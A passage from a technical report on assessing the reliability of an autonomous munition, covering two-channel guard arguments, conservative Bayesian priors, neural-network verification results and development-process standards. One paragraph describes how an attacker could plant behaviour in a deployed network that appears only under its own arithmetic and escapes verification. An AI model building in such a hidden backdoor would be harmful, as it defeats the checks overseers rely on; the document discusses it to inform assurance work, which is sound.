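A 90% probability of perfection for the guard is most useful in combination with a failure rate for the rest of the munition. Engineers have long built critical systems with two channels, meaning components that can each bring the system to a safe state. They cannot calculate how often both channels fail together by multiplying the two failure rates, because the same demands can be hard for both. Suppose 2% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on half of those and on no others. Each channel then has a pfd of 1%, and multiplying gives one joint failure in 10,000 demands. Even if the channels' failures on hard demands are independent, both actually fail once in 200 demands.

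Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by replacing one failure rate with a probability of imperfection. Channel A is complex and fails on a proportion p of demands. Channel B is simple and has a probability b of being imperfect. Their argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B also fails. A perfect B never fails, so every system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
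2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand. Once p and b are known, learning that fact does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

The result is

system pfd ≤ p × b

If A fails on 1 demand in 100 and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. By the classical method, it takes about 300 failure-free tests to show that A fails at most once in 100 demands, and it would take about 3,000 to show 1 in 1,000 for the whole system by testing alone.

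In the munition, A is the network plus the ordinary targeting and navigation software, and B is the guard. A fails when it proposes an attack that breaks the guard's rules. The argument does not require understanding how the network works. The developer can retrain the network without weakening the case for the guard, as long as the information passed between them keeps the same meaning. If an enemy learned to make A fail on every demand, a perfect guard would still block every forbidden attack.

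The figure of 0.001 applies to one demand and would mislead an army interested in the whole fleet. Because every munition carries the same guard program, there is a 90% chance that the program is perfect and the fleet makes no forbidden attacks over 10,000 demands, and a 10% chance that it is imperfect and the fleet makes perhaps 100. The average is ten forbidden attacks, but the chance of none is at least 90%. If the pfd were exactly 0.001, the average would be the same, but the chance of none would be less than 0.01%.

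### Uncertainty about the two numbers

An assessor will not know p and b exactly. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, derived a rule for this case, which amounts to multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that p is at most 0.01 and 90% confident that b is at most 0.1. The product can exceed 0.001 only if at least one of these claims is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the product is at most 0.001.

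An assessor can be uncertain about b, even though b is itself a probability, if b is the proportion of imperfect programs that a development process would produce. This is one of the two meanings that Zhao and colleagues give it. An assessor who uses b only to express personal belief has no further uncertainty about b to add.

If the assessor cannot rule out that the system always fails when the claims are wrong, the remaining 15% doubt raises the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand from 0.001 to about 0.15. As with the confidence bounds discussed earlier, almost all of this probability comes from the doubt.

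*Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that the assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does is cautious before testing but can become far too optimistic afterwards. Suppose that in a trial A proposes an attack outside the area and the guard, B, blocks it. Under the assumption, an imperfect guard could not have done that, so this single success raises the probability that the guard is perfect from 90% to 100%.

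The assessor can avoid this by dropping the assumption once tests begin and giving an imperfect guard an unknown failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then applies to the guard, but only forbidden proposals from A count as demands on it. If A makes one such proposal per hundred demands, 30,000 test demands include about 300 demands on the guard, and the fleet's service life includes about 100. The ratio of test demands to service demands is the same as before, so a 90% prior again gives a worst-case chance of 99% that the guard blocks every forbidden attack.

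The developer could also send millions of made-up positions directly to the guard at almost no cost. Such tests may expose a coding error, but they do not reduce the doubts about the real position data.

### Guards for area, time and abort

American policy already calls for the behaviour such a guard enforces. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions, and to stop or seek further operator input if it cannot.

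| Rule | What the guard checks | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The target's position is inside the stored boundary | The munition's position and its estimate of where the target is |
| Time | The clock has not reached the deadline | A clock that nobody can set back |
| Abort | No abort signal has arrived | A radio link that works when needed |

The last rule has to specify whether the guard allows attacks when the radio link is lost. If it does, an enemy can stop the army from calling off an attack by jamming the radio. If the guard instead blocks attacks unless a permission signal keeps arriving, jamming disables the munition. Engineers can prove that a program follows either rule, but the army has to decide which failure it would rather accept.

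In run-time assurance, a simple component monitors a complex one in operation and overrides it when necessary. Littlewood and Rushby note that aircraft guidelines already allow a function needing the highest level of assurance to combine a channel built to a lower level with a monitor built to the highest.

The US Air Force uses the same idea in the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. The system compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map and briefly takes over the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third. They accepted that it would fail to prevent some collisions so that it would seldom interfere needlessly. An army would probably make the opposite choice for the munition's area rule, because wasting a munition is much less serious than attacking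 a village.

A guard can enforce only what someone can specify, and nobody can specify a tank in terms of pixels, or a surrender in any terms. Suppose that without a guard the munition would make one false engagement in 1,000 demands, and that one in ten of these would be outside the permitted area. A perfect guard would prevent that tenth, lowering the total to 9 in 10,000. The multiplication rule applies only to attacks outside the area, because the guard can't stop the munition from mistakenly attacking a tractor inside it.

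### When both channels trust the same sensor

The multiplication rule also assumes that the two channels have no common cause of failure. As noted earlier, a wrong position can defeat even a flawless area check, and a false satellite signal would mislead the navigation software as well. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such failures. With M as the chance of a failure through something both channels share, the bound becomes

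M + p × b

The table shows the bound for three guards, with p still 1 in 100, first with no shared failures and then with one shared failure per 1,000 demands.

| Chance that the guard is imperfect | No shared failures | Shared failures on 1 demand in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 990 |

When the sensors are the weak point, further work on the proof gains almost nothing. In Littlewood and Rushby's example of a well-built two-channel system, common causes contribute 1 in 100,000, half of the total pfd. They add that British assessors seldom accept a claim below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about common causes always remains.

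The developer could give the guard its own source of position data, such as motion sensors that track the flight from the launch point. A false satellite signal would then affect only one channel. But motion sensors drift, so the two positions will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, and the guard will block valid attacks.

### When holding fire is the dangerous choice

*Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* lists a guaranteed safe state among the conditions for the two-channel result. A reactor has one, because either channel can shut it down. For the munition, not attacking is usually safer, but it leaves an armed aircraft flying on limited fuel. The developer must still show that it will land or destroy itself where it harms nobody.

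A guard also introduces a new kind of failure, because it can block a correct action. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that a 1 in 1,000 probability of imperfection is low enough to make a monitor valuable against dangerous actions. If needless interventions would have serious consequences, they would want a probability of about 1 in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene by mistake.

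In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines flight worked exactly as specified and still put the aircraft in danger. Its designers had assumed that a roll rate above 40 degrees a second must be false data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Proving that the monitor's code met its specification would not have helped, because the specified rule was wrong.

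Air defence involves the same conflict. Suppose a missile battery has a perfect guard that forbids shots into a civilian air corridor. In one week, 500 friendly aircraft use the corridor and ten enemy missiles attack, each with a 1 in 50 chance of passing through the corridor. At Patriot's 2003 rate of about one false engagement per 20,500 sorties, the guard prevents an average of 0.024 false engagements. It also stops the battery from firing at an average of 0.2 missiles, or about eight for every false engagement it prevents. If the enemy learns where the corridor is, all ten missiles may come through it.

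## Formal verification and robustness measurement of neural networks

Telling a tractor from a tank depends on the network, not the guard, so a prior about false engagements inside the assigned area needs evidence about the network. Verification tools can sometimes prove that a network satisfies a rule for every input in some range. Where no proof is possible, engineers can estimate how often the network violates the rule.

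### What a verifier proves

Without a definition of a tank in terms of pixels, engineers usually settle for proving local robustness. An engineer takes one image, say of a tractor, and allows every brightness value in it to change by up to a small amount d. The network is robust at that image x if it gives the same answer for every altered image x′:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever no value in x′ differs from its counterpart in x by more than d

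A classifier can be robust and still be wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust. To judge whether an answer is correct, the engineer also needs to know what the original image shows.

The leading tools calculate the range of values each neuron could take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "tractor" is above the highest possible score for "tank", the proof is complete. The calculated ranges are often too wide at first. Suppose two neurons both pass on a value x between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but a calculation from the two ranges alone gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Treating x below 0.5 and x above 0.5 as separate cases halves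 the error. Enough splitting can settle the question, but the number of cases may grow so fast that the tool runs out of time.

### ACAS Xu

Proofs cover a much wider range of situations when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. They have been a standard test for verifiers since Guy Katz and colleagues published ten rules for them in 2017. Each network receives five numbers describing two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. One rule is that it must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, directly ahead and approaching. Such a rule applies to every situation within the stated ranges, not just to inputs near one example.

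The rules and networks combine into 186 queries. The first attempts to settle them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. These tools proved that the network obeys the rule in 139 queries and found an input on which it breaks the rule in the other 47.

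Formal verification could help if a small network steered the munition's final dive, using inputs such as height, speed and the angle to the target. A verifier might prove that the network never commands a turn beyond a set limit. But this kind of proof covers one decision at a time, so proving that the munition never leaves its area would also require a model of how it flies.

### How far verifiers get with images

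Even a small photograph contains thousands of input values. The table shows what the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, achieved in the 2026 competition.

| Task | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, with a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable, mostly hard cases | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
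| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These totals depend on which queries each task's designers chose, so they are not general success rates. The size of the permitted change matters more. In the indoor task, the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The munition moves much further than that between two video frames.

The object detector is the closest match to the munition's network, although its images are only 52 pixels wide. A proof for this detector shows that at least one of its boxes still identifies the original object, such as a tractor. This guards against missed objects but does not rule out a second box that labels the tractor a tank, so it gives little support to a claim about false engagements.

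For classifiers, the most informative figure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. One network trained for certified accuracy classifies 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If each brightness value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255, its certified accuracy is 66.0%, and the verifier timed out on another 6.6% of the images. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

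### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

An assessor must also allow for mistakes in the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case, the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The judges can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 image queries, the winner proved 123, while a lower-placed tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The designers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples, and warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. The results don't show whether ACT's extra proofs are valid. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs, like those written with a proof assistant, as a longer-term goal for the competition.

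Even a correct proof usually concerns a slightly different network from the one on the weapon, because the proof treats numbers as exact and the weapon's computer rounds them. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Chips that perform many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

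*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the deployed network is a different mathematical object from the exact-arithmetic version that is verified. An attacker can build in behaviour that appears only in a particular deployment environment, and verifying the exact version will not reveal it. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help unless the weapon uses it too. For the munition, the obvious attacker is someone with access to the network before delivery.

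Some newer work addresses this gap, which resembles the one between source code and compiled code. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with rounded arithmetic directly, and PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition now checks every counterexample in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in other environments. The munition's developer would need a proof that covers the munition's own chip.

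### From proved regions to a prior

In their 2020 safety framework, Zhao and colleagues show how robustness proofs could supply a prior. All possible inputs can be pictured as points on a line 100 metres long. A verifier proves the network robust in regions around a number of examples, and these regions together cover 96 metres. If the next input is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, it has a 4% chance of landing in the uncovered share, ε. Even if the network is wrong about every uncovered input, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 4%.

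The bound holds only if the verifier made no mistake and every input in a region has the same true label as the example at its centre. If the assessor's doubts about these two assumptions are 2% and 8%, adding them as for the guard leaves a confidence θ of at least 90%. Taking it as exactly 90% gives

P(pfd ≤ ε) = θ

This is one of the partial priors that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) accepts. Zhao and colleagues say that how to justify θ rigorously is an open problem, and they suggest collecting statistics on how reliable verification tools are. The competition's counts of incorrect results provide some of these statistics, but they omit false proofs that nobody has refuted.

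For a small controller, ε can be zero, because one proof can cover the whole range of inputs. An assessor who is 90% confident in the assumptions then has a 90% prior probability of perfection for that rule, as with the guard.

For images, the uncovered share is almost the whole input space. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. A region in which each number can vary by 2 steps either way covers about (4/255)³⁰⁷² of all possible images, a decimal that begins with more than 5,500 zeros. Weighting images by the operational profile makes more sense, because nearly all possible images are meaningless noise. Even then, few new images would fall inside a region around an earlier one, because two photographs of the same tractor taken a second apart usually differ by more than 2 steps in many places.

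The assessor could instead run the verifier on a fresh sample of images and count how many it certifies. The first CIFAR-10 network above leaves 34% uncertified. With a pfd of 34%, the munition would have less than a 2% chance of handling ten demands without an error. Ordinary testing of the same network gives an error rate of 16.5%. Certification can never give a lower error rate than ordinary testing on the same sample, because every certified image is also correctly classified. However, certification also measures the share of correct answers that an enemy could not change with small alterations.

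### Adding up the cells

Dong and colleagues, two of whom work at Dstl, replace the all-or-nothing proof with an estimated failure rate for each small region. They first demonstrate the method on a network that predicts the colour of points in a square with sides of length 1.

1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** The closest two points with different colours are 0.004013 apart, so they make each cell 0.004 wide. A cell that small should contain only one colour. This gives 62,500 cells.
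2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** They spread every data point into a smooth bump and add the bumps together. The height of the total at each cell gives its estimated frequency.
3. **Estimate the misclassification rate in each cell.** They sample random points in the cell and compare the network's answers with the cell's true label. Labelled data in the cell supply that label. In an empty cell, the network's own majority answer serves instead. If a cell contains data with different labels, they assume that the network always fails there.
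4. **Multiply and add.** The estimated pfd is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's frequency times its misclassification rate.

Suppose the munition had only three cells, which occurred 70%, 29% and 1% of the time, and the network misclassified 0.1%, 1% and 20% of the images in them. Multiplying each cell's frequency by its error rate gives 0.07%, 0.29% and 0.20%. The pfd is the sum, 0.56%, and the rarest cell contributes more than a third of it.

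Photographs have far too many cells for this. Dong and colleagues compress each CIFAR-10 photograph into 16 numbers, estimate frequencies from those numbers, and test a random sample of regions around decoded images. They compare a normally trained network with one trained adversarially, on images that an attack had altered to mislead it.

| Data | Error on test data | Estimate from cells |
|---|---|---|
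| Points, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

These results are from 2021 and cover demonstration networks. The best classifiers now do much better, but the munition needs a pfd of about 0.001%. The lowest estimate in the table is nearly 500 times as high, which would mean about 49 errors by the fleet in 10,000 demands.

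The disagreement between the two columns is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the method. The method assumes that the data come from the operational profile. If the test points do too, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of the pfd, and the two columns should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates for the points to the robustness of those networks.

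The empty cells are a more likely cause. If the network labels everything in an empty cell a tank when all of it is tractors, the vote makes "tank" the true label, and the recorded error is 0% instead of 100%. This would explain why the gap is tenfold with sparse data but small with dense data. The smoothing may also contribute, because the bumps in the main example are about fifty times wider than a cell.

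The stated margin of error looks too narrow as well. For the main example, the published upper limit with 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That limit matches the paper's formula only if the column labelled variance contains standard deviations. If the label is right, the limit should be 0.88%.

On CIFAR-10, the normally trained network classifies more photographs correctly than the other network but does worse on randomly altered versions of them. The cell-based method counts both, so it ranks the normally trained network lower. An assessor would have to know how often such alterations will occur when the munition is used before preferring either measure.

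Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy too much. Dong and colleagues trained a ground robot to detect five kinds of traffic sign and scored its performance, with 1 for a perfect detector. Adversarial training reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.81. For one-way signs, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.52 on the test images. They warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

### The same assumptions on a battlefield

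Dong and colleagues admit that their data may not match actual use, because developers often collect similar numbers of images for every class. They say an assessor can reweight the data, add simulated images or update the profile during operation, all without anyone labelling the new images. This would be an advantage for the munition, because a reconnaissance drone could film the area a week before an attack and the assessor could recalculate the sum without testing the network again.

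An enemy who puts nets over tractors on the last night would make the new profile wrong too. The assessor could then use the highest failure rate in any cell, since no mixture of cells can have a higher one. But the method gives a rate of 100% to every cell with conflicting labels, so this limit may be useless.

The assumption that each cell has one true label is harder to defend. For vehicles under camouflage nets, or a tank whose crew has surrendered by radio, the distance between classes is zero, so no cell is small enough. Dong and colleagues believe that every real classification problem has some minimum distance between classes, and they suggest re-estimating it as data arrive. Even where a minimum exists, the estimate can be too large but never too small, because the closest pair in a sample can't be closer than the closest pair overall. Cells based on that estimate may therefore contain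 more than one class.

The paper defends majority voting on the grounds that errors are rare when the network is good. It concedes that this is a strong assumption if the network does worse than guessing in some regions, and it proposes finding those regions or paying people to label more cells. A good decoy creates such a region. The network gives the same wrong answer to every slightly altered image of the decoy, so the vote is unanimous and the estimated error is zero.

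The method also treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, which is reasonable for camera noise but not for an enemy who deliberately picks an input that the network misclassifies. It estimates a misclassification rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ in the cell around one handwritten digit, but a standard attack found a misclassified version of that digit only 5% beyond the cell's edge.

Only a proof could rule out every bad input inside a cell. Dong and colleagues tried a verifier on four cells, and it could not prove that any of them was free of bad inputs. They suggest giving a cell partial credit for whatever part a verifier can prove. But with 3,072 dimensions, a proved region that reached 99.9% of the way to every edge would cover less than 5% of the cell's volume. Verifiers have improved since then, but the CIFAR-10 cells were more than three times as wide as the 8-step regions in the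 2026 competition, where certified accuracy was about 35%.

Finally, the calculation treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which Dong and colleagues say is hard to justify. A mistake in the profile or the voting rule affects thousands of cells at once, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

They defend their method in general by saying they doubt any other achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. They also tested it on a medical decision tool with 11 inputs, where their estimate matched one from 100,000 random samples. This result supports the method for problems with few inputs, but does not settle how to label an empty cell in a space of images.

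### Situations instead of cells

Herd and colleagues use the same sum of products, but they replace the tiny cells with situations such as rain at night, each with its own record. When the sensor data don't show whether it was raining, they divide the observation between the two possibilities. They don't need a minimum distance between classes or a vote by the network.

The estimate reflects the uncertainty about situations without data. In the usual setting, the estimated failure rate after n observations with k failures is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so an unobserved situation starts at 50%. If fog accounts for 1% of the munition's demands and nobody has tested it there, fog adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated pfd. After 300 failure-free demands in fog, its contribution falls to about 1 in 30,000, which is still more than three times the limit of 1 in 100,000 for all conditions together.

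That starting point is again the uniform prior, which only appears cautious, as described earlier. An assessor could keep the division into situations and apply CBI within each one, but would then need a separate justified prior for fog, for snow and for every other situation on the list.

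## Development process assurance

Proofs and measurements don't give the assessor a strong prior for the network, so the developer may point to the care taken in building the munition. Safety standards require more careful development for software whose failure would do more harm, and some list failure probabilities beside the levels of care. An assessor could easily mistake those probabilities for what careful development achieves.

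### How standards match rigour to harm

The electronics standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the failure probability bands it sets for functions that act only on demand. SIL 1 covers a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each further level divides both limits by ten, so SIL 4, the highest, covers 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A designer works out how low the pfd must be, finds the matching level and applies the development methods recommended for it.

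Aircraft software follows DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011 with few changes to the core text. Its software levels depend on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives these figures for DO-178B and the regulations around it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives to meet |
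|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | none given | 28 |

The objectives include reviews, tests, links from each requirement to the code, and documents. People outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, yet its tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower.

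Rushby gives one explanation for the rate of one in a billion, which does not come from experience with software. In it, 100 aircraft of a type fly about 10 million hours in total over their lifetimes, and each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures each. For the fleet to have an expected total of no more than about one catastrophe, each of those 100 failures can have a rate of about one in a billion per hour.

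The American military standard for system safety is *MIL-STD-882E*. The version in force is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) shows that an Air Force test centre still worked to it in May 2026. Engineers assess most hazards by combining the severity of an accident with its probability, but for software the standard replaces the probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

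The munition would be in the "autonomous" category, because nothing else can detect a wrong choice of target and intervene in time. A false engagement can kill, so its severity is catastrophic. That category and severity together require the highest level of rigour, which means the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If the developer skips some of this work, the programme must record a higher risk.

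### From a level to a failure rate

Suppose the developer builds all the munition's software to SIL 4 and offers the assessor this argument:

1. The engineers applied every method that the standard recommends for SIL 4.
2. SIL 4 goes with a pfd below 1 in 10,000.
3. The munition's pfd is therefore below 1 in 10,000.

If the argument worked, development records would replace 30,000 failure-free tests. But it also assumes that the methods reliably produce software inside the band. The designer chooses the band, which describes how good the function has to be, before anyone writes the software. Strigini and Povyakalo find no scientific basis for inferring a failure rate from a set of precautions. They add that compliance with a standard is still often the only evidence offered for a low rate.

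The aviation and military standards also reject the inference. DO-178C, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, states that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The 2012 text of *MIL-STD-882E* states that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) lists process evidence and quantitative evidence under separate headings.

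IEC 61508 makes more use of numbers, but its statistical method is also separate from the development methods it recommends. An advisory annex lists how many failure-free demands existing software needs to qualify for each level. For SIL 4 at 95% confidence, the number is 300,000. This is the classical requirement for a pfd of 1 in 100,000, the strict end of the SIL 4 band. A developer who has only followed the recommended methods has none of this evidence.

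The levels also differ between standards. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) compares the American military standard with the main safety standard for car electronics and finds no direct alignment between their risk levels. This suggests that the levels do not all stand for measured failure rates, because those could be converted with simple arithmetic.

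Daniels and Tudor, who both work for software safety companies, distrust most statistical claims about software, including those based on testing. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. A statistician would be very confident in the program after 65,535 successes, but the next run would fail. Full-length test flights would expose such a fault in a munition that restarts its counters at every launch, but they could still miss one that appears only on 29 February. Daniels and Tudor accept that the usual assumption of a constant failure probability may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory between uses. The guard's area check nearly fits that description.

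### Process as evidence that faults are absent

Strigini and Povyakalo instead propose using evidence of a good development process to support a probability that no faults remain, which is the probability of perfection that conservative Bayesian inference needs. Reviews, coding rules and proofs all aim to avoid or remove faults, and for a simple product they may succeed completely.

Rushby uses the same idea to explain why extra work on correctness should make software suitable for more dangerous tasks. Level A software is more likely to be perfect than Level B software. To get a failure rate, an assessor also has to know how often the software would fail if it were imperfect. With a 90% probability of perfection and a pfd of 1 in 1,000 for imperfect software, the average pfd is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. This is the developer's figure again, but it now depends partly on the 1 in 1,000,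 which only testing or use can support.

Strigini and Povyakalo show why the second number matters. If an assessor were 90% sure that an aircraft's software had no faults that could cause a catastrophe, that confidence alone would satisfy the rule that such failures should not be expected in the lifetime of the whole fleet. But few people would accept the aircraft if, in the 10% chance that the software did have such faults, it might crash on one flight in a hundred.

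An assessor can reach a figure such as 90% by estimating how many faults the engineers made and how many they caught. Suppose programs of this kind contain two faults on average before checking, and the checks catch 95% of them. An average of 0.1 faults then remain, and if faults arise independently, the chance that none remain is e^−0.1, or about 90%. But estimating the catch rate requires knowing how many faults the checks missed in earlier programs, and nobody can be certain of that.

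Aviation offers better evidence that a process can work. Daniels and Tudor report that, in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software built to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. More than 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. But the standard may not be the only reason for this record. Rushby also mentions thorough accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design, and a small number of experienced companies with a strong safety culture. A new maker of loitering munitions could follow DO-178B without any of these advantages.

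The record also covers only failures of software to meet its requirements. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs carried weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. In each case the software met its requirements, so it was correct but imperfect, like the A340 software described earlier. Good development therefore gives the assessor more reason to believe that the munition's software meets its specification than that the specification is right.

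### What earlier products reveal about a process

A developer with a good record can argue that the same process has produced many products that never failed. Zhao and colleagues modelled this argument mathematically in 2018. They treat the process as a source of both perfect and faulty products, and use the service records of earlier products to learn what proportion are perfect.

In the simplest version, the process yields a perfect product with probability θ, and every faulty product has the same known pfd, π. If k earlier products have each handled n demands, the chance that none of them ever failed is

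[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ]ᵏ

The assessor doesn't know θ, so the prior is now about the process instead of a single product. Suppose the assessor states a 5% doubt that θ is at least 90%, and nothing else about θ. In the worst case, θ has a 5% probability of being just below 90% and a 95% probability of being exactly 90%. Processes with such similar values of θ would produce practically the same records, so the doubt stays at 5% however many clean products the developer presents.

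A second confidence statement makes learning possible. Suppose the assessor is also 90% confident that θ is at least 99%. The worst prior for the original doubt then puts 5% of its probability just below θ = 90%, 5% at θ = 90% and 90% at θ = 99%.

Now take ten earlier products with 10,000 clean demands each, and let faulty products fail once in 1,000 demands. A faulty product would almost certainly have failed by then, so all ten are very probably perfect. A process with θ = 90% would produce ten perfect products 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one with θ = 99% would do so 90% of the time. The doubt falls to

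(0.05 × 0.35) / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 2.1%

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for this and other records.

| Earlier products | Clean demands on each | Pfd of a faulty product | Doubt that θ is at least 90% (5% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.96% |
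| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

Testing the same ten products on a hundred times as many demands changes almost nothing, because the first 10,000 demands had already exposed any faulty ones. Adding forty more products helps a great deal, because a process with θ = 90% would produce fifty perfect products in a row only 0.5% of the time. But if faulty products fail only once in a million demands, 99% of them survive 10,000 demands, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them from perfect ones.

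Faults that rare would not worry an army whose fleet will face only 10,000 demands. Intermediate failure rates are more difficult. If faulty products fail once in 20,000 demands, the same formula leaves a doubt of 3.6% after ten products have each completed 10,000 demands without failure. A fleet with such a fault would have a 39% chance of at least one false engagement over those 10,000 demands.

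The starting beliefs need as much scrutiny as the results. Before seeing any records, an assessor who accepts both statements gives the next product a probability of perfection of at least 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 93.6%. Suppose a more sceptical assessor starts with a 50% probability that θ is below 90% and a 40% probability that it is at least 99%. The ten products in the first row reduce the first probability to 31%, and it takes fifty to reduce it to 1%.

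Zhao and colleagues call the single known π unrealistic and use it only as an illustration. In a fuller version of the model, faulty products can have any mixture of pfds, and the assessor must state a belief about how often the process produces a faulty product that still passes n tests. This is hard to judge because a fault that has never caused a failure does not appear in the records.

### Too few comparable weapons

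Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers will often have many earlier products to show, and a weapons company is likely to have fewer than most. With three comparable products, each with 10,000 failure-free demands, the doubt in the example falls only from 5% to 3.9%, and the sceptical assessor's doubt falls from 50% to 44%. Each product would also need to have completed the whole service life of a fleet like the munition's, with somebody checking what every weapon hit.

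In the model, θ belongs to a process applied to a particular kind of problem, so the less similar products a developer may be tempted to add to the list can be misleading evidence. A missile that homes on radar transmitters may come from the same company and follow the same manual as a camera-guided munition. But if the process is good at radar and poor at images, successes with radar overstate the chance that the next camera-guided munition is perfect. A direct predecessor is more relevant evidence, but it supports a different argument.

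The model is more promising for small conventional components. A company might put similar area checks into dozens of products and test each one heavily at low cost. Strigini and Povyakalo expect their approach to suit organisations that already collect such data internally. If long failure-free records show only that the old products are quasi-perfect, the assessor can state a probability that the new one is also quasi-perfect and apply the worst-case formula for a small non-zero floor.

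### What learned perception breaks

Aircraft developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. This is easy for the guard, because one comparison in the code enforces the time limit. The network was trained to tell tractors from tanks, but no particular weight implements the requirement to protect tractors. The developer can trace that requirement to 10,000 labelled pictures of tractors, but this doesn't show what the network learned from them.

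Coverage measures also lose their meaning. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the guard's three conditions (area, time and abort). All three conditions hold in the first test, and a different one fails in each of the other three.

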